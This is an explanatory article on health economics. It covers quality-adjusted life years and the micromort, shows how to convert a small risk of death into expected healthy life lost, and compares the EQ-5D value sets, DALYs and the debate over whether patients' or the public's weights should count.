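# Quality-adjusted lifespan and the value of years in poor health when weighing risks of death

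## What is a quality-adjusted lifespan, and what does a small risk of death cost in it?

A quality-adjusted lifespan is a length of life with each year weighted by the person's health. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year of illness or disability usually falls in between. Health economists use the measure to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that make it more bearable, and public agencies in many countries use it to help decide which medicines to pay for.

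The measure can also be used to work out how bad a risk of death is. On this method, the loss from a death depends on how many more years the person would have lived and how healthy they would have been in those years. Including health is the contested part, because it implies that the same one-in-a-million risk is less bad for a sick person than for a healthy person of the same age. People disagree about whether to accept that, and for which decisions.

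### Counting years, then weighting them

A survival curve plots, for each age, the share of a group still alive. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint a life table for white American males in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. It starts with 100,000 newborns, of whom 2,592 die before their first birthday, so the curve is at 97.4% at age one. The curve then falls slowly for decades and is steepest at 77, the most common age of death.

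Life expectancy is the average number of years a person has left. It equals the area under the survival curve or, counting in whole years, the sum of the chances of being alive in each future year. For example, a patient might be sure to live through this year, with an 80% chance of living through next year, a 50% chance of living through the year after, and no chance of living beyond that. If deaths happen only at the turn of a year, the patient's life expectancy is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 years.

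The figure of 2.3 years is an expected value, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. No such patient lives exactly that long. An operation that gives 20 more years nine times in ten and kills the patient one time in ten has an expected value of 18 more years.

The quality weight is the number given to a year in some state of health. A year with severe arthritis might get 0.6. Researchers derive the weights from surveys that ask people what they would give up for better health. Multiplying time by weight gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so one year in full health and two years at weight 0.5 are each one QALY. A person's total is the sum of the QALYs from each state of health they live in, and time spent dead counts as zero (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*).

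Quality-adjusted life expectancy puts the survival curve and the weights together:

Q = S₁q₁ + S₂q₂ + S₃q₃ + …

Here S is the chance of being alive in a given future year and q is the quality weight of that year. If the patient above has a weight of 0.9 for the first two years and 0.6 for the third, Q is 0.9 + (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.92. The patient can expect 2.3 years of life, which amount to 1.92 QALYs.

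Adjusting for quality can change a comparison of lifespans considerably. Turner and colleagues report that life expectancy at birth in England is 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women, but quality-adjusted life expectancy is 68.21 years for men and 68.24 for women. Women's lead shrinks from more than three and a half years to about eleven days of healthy life because the average year of life has a quality weight of about 0.82 for women and 0.86 for men. We cannot tell from these totals alone whether women are in worse health or answer health questionnaires differently.

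### The micromort

Most risks that people weigh are small, and small probabilities are awkward to talk about. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and a pioneer of decision analysis (the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty), proposed a unit for them in a 1980 paper included in the *Readings*. The unit is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, a general anaesthetic carries a risk of about 1 in 100,000, or 10 micromorts, not counting the risk of the operation itself. In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (1989), Howard put the American risk from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts a year. He had used the same number in his 1980 paper, where he took it from accident statistics for 1966, so it is long out of date.

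Howard reached the unit through a thought experiment in which someone offers you money to swallow a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability p. In his 1980 paper, he calculates how much money a 25-year-old man with 46.2 years of life expectancy would need. Up to a risk of about 1 in 100, the payment rises in proportion to the risk. Beyond that it rises faster, and at a risk of about 10.3% no amount of money is enough, so the man would never play Russian roulette for pay.

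This is why Howard wanted an obviously tiny unit. He thought a person could set one price per micromort and use it for risks up to about 1,000 micromorts, but not for larger ones. Heckerman (2013) shows in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* that if the price simply scaled up, a person who wants $1,000 to accept a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death would agree to certain death for $10 million.

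A micromort measures only the probability of death, so it is the same for a student and a hospice patient. How much each would lose by dying has to be estimated separately.

### What one micromort costs

That missing quantity is Q, the person's remaining QALYs. Suppose someone faces an immediate risk of death p. With probability 1 − p they survive and still have Q ahead of them. With probability p they have nothing. Their expected total is

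(1 − p) × Q + p × 0 = Q − pQ

and so the risk has cost them p × Q. The derivation assumes that death would come at once, that survivors come through no worse than before, and that being dead counts as 0. Whether a person ought to care about the expected total, and nothing else, depends on further conditions about their preferences.

A year has about 526,000 minutes, so a millionth of a QALY is roughly half a minute of healthy life. One micromort therefore reduces a person's expected quality-adjusted lifespan by about half a minute for every QALY they have left.

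A person with 40 years left at a quality weight of 0.9 has 36 QALYs left, and a person with 15 years left at 0.6 has 9. The table also has two in-between cases, in which only the number of years or only the quality weight changes.

| Years left | Quality weight | Remaining QALYs | Healthy life lost per micromort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 | about 19 minutes |
| 15 | 0.9 | 13.5 | about 7 minutes |
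| 40 | 0.6 | 24 | about 13 minutes |
| 15 | 0.6 | 9 | about 5 minutes |

A micromort takes four times as many expected QALYs from the healthier person, mostly because that person has more years left. Cutting the years from 40 to 15 reduces the total from 36 QALYs to 13.5, and lowering the quality weight from 0.9 to 0.6 then reduces it to 9. The number of QALYs lost at each step depends on the order, since lowering the weight first would remove 12 QALYs rather than 4.5. In either order, though, fewer years multiply the total by 0.375 and lower quality multiplies it by about 0.67. Someone who objects to the fourfold gap should probably decide which of these factors bothers them, because counting years alone would still leave a gap of more than two and a half times.

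The formula gives a loss from the anaesthetic of a little over three hours of healthy life for the first person and about 47 minutes for the second. But 10 micromorts is an average over patients, and a frail patient may well face a higher risk. If the second person's risk is four times as high, at 40 micromorts, the two lose the same amount. Poor health often raises p while lowering Q, so the calculation has to include both.

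The calculation also needs a realistic Q. Analysts sometimes give every remaining year a weight of 1 because it is simpler. Turner and colleagues warn that this can overstate losses, especially among older people and people with several illnesses, since average health declines with age even without the disease in question. Using a weight of 1 would raise the first person's loss from 19 minutes to 21 and the second's from 5 to 8.

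The same calculation works for risks that continue for years, applied one year at a time. Howard calculated that an extra 250 micromorts in every remaining year would shorten the 25-year-old's life expectancy by 0.3 years. A rough hand calculation gives a similar figure. In the first year, the extra risk shortens his life expectancy by 250 millionths of 46.2 years, or about four days. The loss is smaller in later years because he has fewer years left. If his remaining life expectancy fell evenly to zero over 46 years, the loss would average about two days a year, or a little over a quarter of a year in total. The real figure is somewhat higher because a man who reaches 71 can still expect to live some years longer.

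The micromort measures only the risk of death, so *On fates comparable to death* (Howard, 1984) added a second unit, the microdisability, for hazards that might leave someone severely disabled. QALYs measure both outcomes on one scale. Suppose the first person runs a one-in-a-million chance of an injury that would lower their weight from 0.9 to 0.6 for all 40 years. The injury would take 12 QALYs, compared with 36 for death, so the expected loss is about 6 minutes, a third of the loss from a micromort. The method can make this comparison because it treats a fall in quality and a loss of years as exchangeable, which is also why it treats a sick person's death as a smaller loss.

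### Who built the measure

The idea of a quality-adjusted lifespan came out of a 1968 study in which Klarman, Francis and Rosenthal compared transplants with dialysis for patients with kidney failure. They counted the years each treatment added and rated a year after a transplant as 25% better than a year on dialysis, according to *Problematic cost–utility analysis of interventions for behavior problems in children and adolescents*.

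The origin of the name is less clear. MacKillop and Sheard (2018), in *Quantifying life*, a history based on archives and 44 interviews, credit Bush, Fanshel and Chen, who published an analysis of tuberculosis testing in 1972, but note that others dispute this. *Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners* dates the term to 1976. In 1980, some years after QALYs came into use, Pliskin and colleagues worked out what must be true of a person's preferences for QALYs to represent them.

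Meanwhile, British researchers were working on their own version. The psychiatrist Rachel Rosser and her husband Vincent Watts, an operational researcher, interviewed patients and doctors to score how ill hospital patients were before and after treatment. Perfect health on their scale was 497, a number other people couldn't interpret. In 1982 Alan Williams, an economist at the University of York, proposed combining such scores with life expectancy. He also proposed the scale from 0 to 1. Three years later he ranked heart bypass surgery against hip replacements and advice to stop smoking in the *British Medical Journal*, in terms that doctors could follow. By MacKillop and Sheard's account, government economists quickly adopted the idea and for a long time kept part of their work on it from ministers. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which has advised the British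 health service on treatments since 1999, based its work on the QALY.

### Accepting a risk, paying to avoid it, funding its removal

People use p × Q to answer quite different questions, and an answer to one of them does not carry over to the others.

A person deciding whether to take a risk can compare the expected loss with the benefit. Suppose someone values a day's climbing as much as an extra hour of healthy life. By the formula, the person with 36 QALYs should accept up to about 3 micromorts for it, and the person with 9 should accept up to nearly 13. The calculation counts only the climber's own life. In his 1980 paper, Howard held that only the person at risk, or an agent that person has chosen, may ethically use his methods.

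How much a person would pay to avoid a risk also depends on their income and their other uses for the money, so the second person in the table would not necessarily pay a quarter of what the first would. Hammitt (2002), in *QALYs versus WTP* (willingness to pay), argues that the two approaches rest on different assumptions and lead to systematically different conclusions about people who differ in age, existing illness or income.

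A public body that funds health care has to add up the QALYs of different people. In 1986 a BBC programme gave an imaginary health authority £200,000 to spend. It could buy 10 QALYs with kidney dialysis, 266 with hip replacements or 1,197 with anti-smoking messages. The usual rule for adding up QALYs is that "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", whoever gets it. Under that rule, preventing the death of the person with 36 QALYs counts for as much as preventing the deaths of four people with 9 each. Someone could use the formula to decide about their own climbing trips and still reject it for comparing different people.

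*Health economics and health preference concepts to orthopedics practitioners* holds that the QALY was not designed for decisions about a single patient. That fairly describes how health services came to use it, but it fits the theory less well, since Pliskin and colleagues started from one person's preferences about their own health. Their derivation does not support counting everyone's QALYs equally, which is a separate value judgement.

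## How are the quality weights measured?

The calculations so far have taken quality weights, such as 0.6 for severe arthritis, as given. Most of the surveys behind such weights ask people how large a risk of death, or how much shorter a life, they would accept to be rid of a condition. Different questions produce different weights for the same condition, and the gap is sometimes wide. Since remaining QALYs are years multiplied by weights, a weight that is 10% too high overstates the loss from a micromort by 10%.

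### Four kinds of question

Take a man with severe arthritis who can expect 15 more years. In a standard gamble, an interviewer offers him an imaginary operation. It either cures him completely, and he lives the same 15 years in full health, or it kills him at once. Would he have it if it killed one patient in a hundred? What about one in two? The interviewer moves the odds up and down until he can't decide. Suppose that happens at a 15% risk of death. If he declines, he has 15 years at an unknown weight q. If he accepts, he has an 85% chance of 15 years at weight 1 and a 15% chance of nothing. He finds these equally good, so

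15 × q = (0.85 × 15 × 1) + (0.15 × 0)

and q is 0.85. The 15 years cancel, which means the weight is 1 minus the risk of death he would accept.

The standard gamble is therefore itself a trade of death risk against health. The formula p × Q goes from a weight to the cost of a risk, and the standard gamble runs the same reasoning backwards. It does so at enormous risks, though. A 15% risk is 150,000 micromorts, while a general anaesthetic carries about 10, and Howard trusted a fixed price per micromort only up to about 1,000. Anyone who measures a weight with a standard gamble and then applies it to the anaesthetic is assuming that people treat risk in the same way across that whole range. (How much risk patients accept from real surgeons is a separate matter.)

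The time trade-off involves no risk. The interviewer asks the man to choose between 10 years with arthritis and a shorter time in full health, both followed by death. If he finds 8 years in full health equally good, then 10 × q = 8 × 1, and q, his weight for arthritis, is 0.8. In general, the weight is x/t, where t is the time in poor health and x is the time in full health he finds equally good. This formula is correct only if he values a year in a given state of health the same whenever it comes, so that the two years he gives up at the end count as much as the first two.

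Rating scales ask people to score health directly. In EuroQol's *EQ-5D-5L* (2009), a health questionnaire, people mark how good their health is today on a line from 0, the worst health they can imagine, to 100, the best. To turn a mark into a quality weight, a researcher also needs to know where the person would put being dead. If someone puts arthritis at 60, being dead at 10 and full health at 100, the weight for arthritis is (60 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.56. Rating scales are quick and cheap, but people give up nothing by choosing a low mark. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) repeats the agency's rule that weights must come from a choice-based method, which excludes rating scales.

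In a discrete choice experiment, people see two descriptions of health and pick the better one, without having to find an exact point of indifference. Researchers put many pairs to many people and estimate the gap in value between two descriptions from the share of people who prefer each. In the usual statistical model, the gap is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. If 73% of people prefer A to B, the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and if 88% prefer A, it is about 2.

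Those units are arbitrary, so researchers must convert them to the scale from 0 to 1. One way is to include length of life in the descriptions. If an extra year in full health adds 0.30 to an option's appeal in the model and an extra year with arthritis adds 0.21, the weight for arthritis is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7.

### One patient and five questions

Interviewing every patient in every drug trial like this would be slow, and distressing for some of them. Instead, patients fill in a short questionnaire about their health, and researchers conduct much longer interviews with a separate sample of the public to value the states of health that the questionnaire can describe. A value set is the table that links patients' answers to the public's values. Whether patients themselves should do the valuing is disputed.

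The usual questionnaire in Britain is the EQ-5D. It covers five aspects of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version, from 1990, has three possible answers to each question, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible health states.

A 55-year-old woman with a bad back, for example, walks, washes and works as usual, but she has some pain every day and it makes her feel low. She ticks the first answer for mobility, self-care and usual activities, and the middle answer, "moderate", for pain and for anxiety or depression. Researchers write her state as 11122.

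The first British value set comes from a survey in 1993 of 3,395 people. A team at the University of York used the time trade-off answers of 2,995 of them, about a dozen answers each. They asked about only 43 states and used a statistical model to fill in the rest. Paul Dolan published the result in 1997. Devlin, Abangma and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting uncertainty as standard errors around point estimates of values*, reran the model on the original data and got almost exactly the same deductions:

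| | Middle answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.313 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.213 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.385 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

Two further deductions apply at most once each. Anyone who reports a problem loses 0.081, and anyone who gives the worst answer to any question loses another 0.269.

The woman starts at 1. She loses 0.081 for having any problem, 0.123 for moderate pain and 0.071 for moderate anxiety or depression, which leaves 0.725. If her pain became extreme, her weight would fall to about 0.19. About half of that drop comes from the extra pain and half from the one-off deduction of 0.269. That deduction best fitted the answers from 1993, but it creates a sharp drop in the weights. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, note that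 it applies to 211 of the 243 states, 210 of which have weights below 0.5.

Devlin and colleagues calculated standard errors of only about 0.01 for these weights. But as they point out, such standard errors are calculated on the assumption that the model is correct. They don't measure how much the weights would change with a different model, questionnaire or generation of respondents.

### How the newer weights differ

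A later version of the questionnaire, released in 2009, has five answers to each question. It adds "slight" between none and moderate, and "severe" between moderate and the worst. That makes 3,125 possible states. The woman with the bad back may well have ticked "moderate" only because the alternatives were "none" and "extreme". Suppose she ticks "slight" for both on the new form.

Britain took a long time to agree on weights for the new form. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), the study behind the England value set, combined ten time trade-offs and seven discrete choices from each of 996 people. An independent review then raised concerns about how some interviewers had worked and about respondents who gave worse health states higher weights than better ones. Answers also clustered at easy values such as 1, 0.5 and 0. The review's findings remain contested, but NICE declined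 to use the set and asked for a new study.

Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) reported that study in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. They interviewed 1,200 adults across the four nations of the UK, nearly all by video call, and used only time trade-offs. Each person valued ten states between January and September 2023, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists. Participants could then flag answers they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded those. The interviews covered 102 states, so the weights for the other 3,023 again come from a model.

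Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, list the new weights for some common states. Slight anxiety or depression costs 0.041 and slight pain another 0.056, so the woman now gets 0.903. The three value sets compare as follows. (A weight below zero belongs to a state that people on average judged worse than being dead.)

| | 1997 UK set | 2018 England set | 2026 UK set |
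|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Method | time trade-off | time trade-off and discrete choice | time trade-off |
| Woman with a bad back | 0.725 | 0.859 | 0.903 |
| Worst possible state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

Her back is no better in the last column than in the first. Part of the difference in weight comes from the form, which now lets her call her pain slight, and part from the values people put on the answers. The gap between 0.859 and 0.903 comes from the values, since her answers are identical in both.

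The ranking of problems has changed too. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from OHE, a health economics research institute in London, describes anxiety or depression and usual activities as relatively more important than in the 1990s, and mobility and self-care as relatively less so. Pain remains the biggest concern. The British may now care more about their mental health, but OHE warns that changes in the questionnaire and the interviews may also have contributed. For example, the worst answer for mobility used to be "confined to bed", which is much worse than the current one, being unable to walk.

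NICE has used the new set in its standard analyses since 27 August 2026. Before that it converted five-level answers into weights on the 1997 scale. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied both approaches to the same answers from 7,169 adults. The average weight was 0.833 with the old conversion and 0.891 with the new set. Among people who called their own health very bad, the average was 0.243 with the new set and 0.313 with the 2018 set, mainly because the new set deducts more for severe pain.

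Biz and colleagues put the new weights into the models behind 39 past NICE decisions. For cancer drugs, which typically work by adding years of life, the estimated gain in QALYs rose by 12.5% on average. For drugs that made life better without making it longer, the gain fell by 37.5%, and the cost of each QALY rose by 61.4%. Higher weights for poor health make an extra year in poor health worth more, but they leave less to gain from improving health. NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because treatments for them may look like worse value.

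Higher weights always increase the estimated loss from a risk of death. If the woman has 25 years left and her health doesn't change, the 1997 set gives her 18.1 remaining QALYs and the 2026 set gives her 22.6. Her expected loss from one micromort is about 9.5 minutes of healthy life on the old weights and about 12 on the new. Raising the weights for people in poor health narrows the gap between the loss from a sick person's death and the loss from a healthy person's.

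### Why the methods disagree

If people cared only about expected QALYs, the standard gamble and the time trade-off would give the same weight, but the standard gamble usually gives a higher one. Economists used to explain this by saying that people care more about the near future than the distant future. That makes them more willing to give up years at the end of life, so the time trade-off overstates how bad they find the condition. Suppose the man with arthritis discounts each later year by 5%. If he says 8 healthy years are as good as 10 with arthritis, the time trade-off gives a weight of 0.80, but the weight that fits his preferences is about 0.84. The standard gamble avoids this problem because he lives equally long whether he is cured or declines the operation.

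In 2002 the health economist Han Bleichrodt argued that this explanation was incomplete because it assumed that people handle risk as expected utility theory prescribes. Psychologists had already found that people instead give small probabilities too much weight and dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Both tendencies make the man with arthritis more reluctant to have the operation.

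His answer of 15% can show how much this might matter. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated both effects from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles for money. On their estimates, people treat a 15% chance of a loss as if it were about 22% and an 85% chance of a gain as if it were about 65%, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. The man starts from life with arthritis, so a cure is a gain of 1 − q for him and death is a loss of q. He is undecided when

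0.65 × (1 − q) = 2.25 × 0.22 × q

and this gives a weight of about 0.57, compared with the 0.85 from the simple formula. Overweighting the small risk would by itself bring 0.85 down to 0.75, and loss aversion by itself would bring it down to 0.72.

The 0.57 is only an illustration. Students gambling for money may not behave like patients gambling with their lives, and the equation assumes that the man treats his present health as the starting point. But if the correction is even half right, the standard gamble overstates his weight considerably. With 15 years left, he loses an expected 6.7 minutes of healthy life per micromort at a weight of 0.85 and 4.5 minutes at 0.57.

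Loss aversion affects the time trade-off too. Giving up years feels like a loss, so the man gives up too few. Bleichrodt added that people focus on the unit they answer in, here years, which makes them even more reluctant to give years up. Both effects push the weight up, whereas discounting pushes it down, so the biases in the time trade-off partly cancel, while those in the standard gamble mostly add up. Bleichrodt thought this could explain why time trade-off weights seemed to match people's preferences better. This is a reasonable case for preferring the time trade-off, but the errors may not cancel exactly, and they may cancel for one person and not for another.

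Rating scales also produce weights that are closer together than those from time trade-offs. The York team collected ratings in 1993, and a value set made from them gives the woman with the bad back about 0.70, close to the 0.725 from time trade-offs. If her pain is extreme, though, she gets about 0.40 rather than 0.19. The pattern was similar in Cheng and Li's Scottish survey. Adults rated their own health at 73 out of 100 on average, and their answers to the five questions gave a weight of 0.827. Among people unable to work because of long-term sickness or disability, the average rating was 43, slightly above the average weight of 0.389. The comparison is rough, because 0 on the rating scale means the worst health imaginable, while a weight of 0 means being dead. People also seem to spread their ratings across whatever scale they are given.

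The effect of discrete choices is harder to isolate. The 2018 set, which used them, has a much higher weight for the worst state than the 2026 set, which did not. Cheng, Li and Thakumar list the method among the likely reasons, but the studies also used different samples and statistical models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the method.

### Counting losses instead of gains

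The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health each country loses to illness and injury, uses a related unit, the disability-adjusted life year or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. For any disease,

DALYs = years lived with disability + years of life lost

The first term needs a disability weight for each condition. This weight is scored in the opposite direction from the quality weight, so 0 is full health and 1 is a condition as bad as being dead.

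In the 1990s, health professionals set the disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease study. For the 2010 edition, researchers asked the public instead, interviewing 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and surveying another 16,328 online. Each question described two people with different health problems and asked which of them was healthier. As in a discrete choice experiment, the more respondents agreed on the answer, the further apart the researchers placed the two conditions. They used these distances to order 220 conditions along a single scale.

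To fix 0 and 1 on the line, they asked some of the online group to compare a health programme that prevented 1,000 cases of a rapidly fatal illness with one that prevented a larger number of cases of a non-fatal illness that causes lifelong problems. If someone thinks that preventing 5,000 cases of deafness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the implied weight for deafness is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

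These questions are about who is healthier or which programme does more for health, not what anyone would give up. So a disability weight is not simply 1 minus a quality weight, even though both scales run from 0 to 1. The answers also depend on the wording. The 2010 weight for complete hearing loss was 0.033, but it rose to 0.215 after researchers rewrote the description to mention difficulty in communicating and its emotional effects.

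Years lived with disability are the number of people who have a condition multiplied by its weight. The 2013 revision of the study gave moderate depression a weight of 0.396, so 1,000 people living with it for a year together lose 396 years of healthy life. For someone with several conditions, the study multiplies the fractions of full health that each one leaves. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore combine to 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44, rather than their sum, 0.5.

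The study calculates years of life lost differently, by multiplying the deaths at each age by the years a person of that age could still expect to live in a reference life table. The table is the same for every country and both sexes. The 2010 table uses the lowest death rate at each age in any country with more than 5 million people, which gives a life expectancy at birth of 86 years. A person who dies at 60 loses about 28 years in this table, whatever their health.

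The study does not reduce the years of life lost when the person who died was already ill. Suppose two women die of flu at 60. One was healthy. The other had severe lung disease, with a disability weight of about 0.4, and would probably have died at 70 anyway. Each death adds 28 years of life lost to the total. For the second woman, the quality-adjusted method would count ten years at a weight of about 0.6, or about 6 QALYs.

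Analysts who use DALYs to judge a treatment can also get a figure close to 6. If a flu treatment saves the second woman, she dies at 70, when her remaining life expectancy in the table is about 19 years. The years of life lost fall by 9, from 28 to 19. But she also lives ten more years with lung disease, which adds 4 years lived with disability. Saving her averts about 5 DALYs, even though her death would have counted as 28 in the burden study.

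## Who should judge how bad a year is, and can it be worse than being dead?

The weight of about 0.6 for the woman with severe lung disease came from members of the public, few of whom are likely to have had the disease. The British value sets also rely on people imagining illnesses. People who live with an illness or disability often give their own lives a higher weight than outsiders do, which matters a great deal when weighing risks of death.

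Suppose someone has 15 years left in a condition that the public rates at 0.5 and the people who have it rate at 0.8. On the public's weight, this person has 7.5 QALYs left and loses about 4 minutes of healthy life per micromort. On the patients' weight, both figures are 60% higher, at 12 QALYs and a little over 6 minutes. But a cure would then add only 0.2 QALYs a year instead of 0.5, so treatments that relieve the condition look 60% less valuable. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 papers on whose weights to use and found people on both sides claiming that their choice was better for patients. Both sides are right about some treatments, because patients' weights give more value to extending life and the public's give more to relieving the condition.

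### How big the gap is

In the best-known study, *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, though most outsiders think such lives undesirable. Participants explained both good and poor ratings by the balance between body, mind and spirit and by their relationships with the people around them. The EQ-5D has no separate question about relationships.

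This was a qualitative study, and calling your life good is different from giving it a high quality weight, because a person can be content and still be willing to give up several years of life for a cure. To compare weights, researchers have to ask patients and other people to consider the same trade-off.

*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) is a meta-analysis of 30 studies that compared patients' weights with those of other people, mostly members of the public but also some health professionals and patients' relatives. Patients gave higher weights, but the average gap was small, at 0.20 standard deviations. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.05 with the time trade-off and 0.01 with the standard gamble, and the latter could easily be chance.

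Those averages combine two situations. In 22 of the time trade-off comparisons, patients and the other group both valued a health state from a written description, and the gap was 0.02. In the other three, patients valued their own health, and the gap was 0.24. Three comparisons are little evidence, and Peeters asks for more research before anyone relies on this difference. The results suggest that patients rate an illness no higher than other people do when they judge it from a description.

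An earlier meta-analysis by Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (2006), pooled 33 articles. The difference between patients' and the public's valuations was close to zero, even where patients valued their own health and the public imagined being in that state. Peeters suspects that they erred by counting several results from the same people as if they were independent. *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* (2022) still described the question as unsettled.

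If the gap is real, it has several possible causes. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, lists three: people picture different things when they read the same description, illness changes how people use the scale, and patients allow for adaptation while the public usually doesn't. Peeters adds loss aversion, since patients asked about their own health would be giving up part of a life they already have.

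The gap also doesn't always run in the same direction. According to ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life* (2014), Matthew Little and colleagues found that weights from people's own experience were higher than the public's for most health states, but gave a lower average for most diseases when both sets were applied to groups of patients. Both can be true because patients are not spread evenly across the states, and many of them must have been in the minority of states where the experience-based weight is lower.

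Mood may partly explain why patients and the public value health states differently. *Investigating the importance of EQ-5D domains and two bolt-on items* (2025) reports that people with acute leukaemia cared less than the public about mobility and self-care, and relatively more about pain and anxiety or depression. Adding a constant to the public's weights would therefore not make them match the patients' weights.

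### What patients over 80 would give up

*Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) is one of the few studies of very old patients. The researchers interviewed 414 patients in four American teaching hospitals, using a time trade-off that asked how much of the next year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health.

On average, patients found a year in their current health as good as 9.7 months in excellent health, a weight of 0.81. The average is misleading because answers varied so much. While 68.6% would give up at most a month of that year for excellent health, 6% would rather have had two weeks or less in excellent health than a year as they were. The Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reported that 41% would not give up any time at all.

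The newspaper reported that doctors were treating these patients for conditions such as pneumonia, heart disease and diabetes, that most had several problems, and that 21% were in pain at least half the time. Only 30.7% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, so many patients who rated it lower still refused to trade more than a month. The correlation between the rating and the trade-off was weak (0.28). Depressed patients were somewhat more willing to give up time.

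The researchers also asked the people who would make decisions for these patients if they couldn't, usually a spouse or adult child, to guess the patient's answer. The guesses were too low by 0.05 on average, or about 18 days in the year. But 61 of these surrogates, about one in five, guessed too low by three months or more, even though they knew the patient personally, unlike people who answer value-set surveys.

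A year later, the researchers asked the surviving patients the same question. The patients were willing to give up slightly less time than before, so their weights rose by 0.04 on average. They may have adapted, or they may have felt better than on the fourth day of a hospital stay. Tsevat thought adaptation had a powerful effect. He told the newspaper about an earlier study in which the answers of people with HIV or AIDS stayed stable even as the disease progressed.

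The sample left out hospice and psychiatric patients and anyone unable to do the interview, so it probably missed many of the people in the worst health. An earlier study, *Health values of the seriously ill*, covered 1,438 hospital patients with diseases so serious that about half were likely to die within six months. Their average weight was 0.73, lower than 0.81 but well above zero.

Another possibility is that the 41% who refused to trade were showing their attitude to death more than the state of their health. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* brings together findings from five research centres that people who care more about prolonging life give up fewer years, whatever health state they are valuing. This is a serious flaw in a measure of how ill someone is, but it may not matter when working out how bad a risk of death is for that person, since how much they want to stay alive is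 close to what has to be measured.

### Adapting, or settling for less

Most of the argument about patients' weights is about adaptation. In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) asked whether adaptation makes patients' answers a bad guide to spending, and responded by distinguishing its different forms. Some of their examples, as quoted by Helgesson and colleagues, look like real improvements in a life. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic may take up wheelchair aerobics, and someone else may get better at using their remaining abilities or change their goals. Other examples are much less welcome. A patient may deny how limited they have become, forget what full health was like, or expect less and put up with it.

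Critics of patients' weights point to the last group. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff and his co-authors discuss the "happy slave", who prefers slavery to freedom but is still worse off for being a slave. By analogy, an illness that rules out work, travel or parenthood may be a loss even to someone who has stopped minding. Defenders reply that outsiders have no good way to tell who has settled for less and who has built a different life that is just as good. Helgesson and colleagues also note that if a health state is only how it feels to the patient, the patient can't be wrong about it.

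The objection is much stronger for cures than for risks of death. Suppose a man has lowered his expectations but enjoys most of his days. If he dies, he loses days he would have enjoyed, and it hardly matters that he once hoped for more. But if doctors could cure him, the options he has stopped thinking about would matter a lot. One might therefore use 0.8 for the loss from his death and 0.5 when working out the gain from a cure.

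A QALY scale can't have one weight for saving a year of life and another for curing the illness. If saving the year counted as 0.8 and curing the patient for that year added 0.5, the total would be 1.3, more than a year in full health can be worth. A single scale for both purposes needs a single weight, which will fit one of them less well.

Adaptation also takes effort, and Dolan has argued that it may be unjust if patients who make that effort then lose out on treatment because they report less to gain. In *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, Stolk and van Nooten (2005) argue that weights should reflect the process of adapting, not how well people are doing once they have adapted.

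### The public, patients, or measured experience

NICE uses the public's weights, and EuroQol, the group behind the EQ-5D, supports that approach. Sweden's agency for drug subsidies prefers weights from people who have the condition. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* gives the case for each: taxpayers pay for the health service, so a representative group of them should set the values it uses, but people who have a condition know it best.

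Taxpayers may well have the right to decide how much to spend on deafness, but that doesn't make them good at judging what deafness is like. Helgesson and colleagues make this objection to the taxpayer argument and to most arguments about social values. A better argument for the public's weights is that people buy insurance before they know which illnesses they will get, so the preferences that count are the ones they have beforehand. The health economist Afschin Gandjour thinks that choosing behind this kind of "veil of ignorance" favours patients' preferences instead, because satisfying those is what raises welfare.

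The evidence mostly goes against another worry, that patients would exaggerate how bad their illness is to get more treatment. When patients' weights differ from the public's, they tend to be higher, which makes treatments that relieve the illness look less valuable. Higher weights make treatments that keep patients alive look more valuable, which reverses the incentive, but there is little sign that people in surveys think about these incentives.

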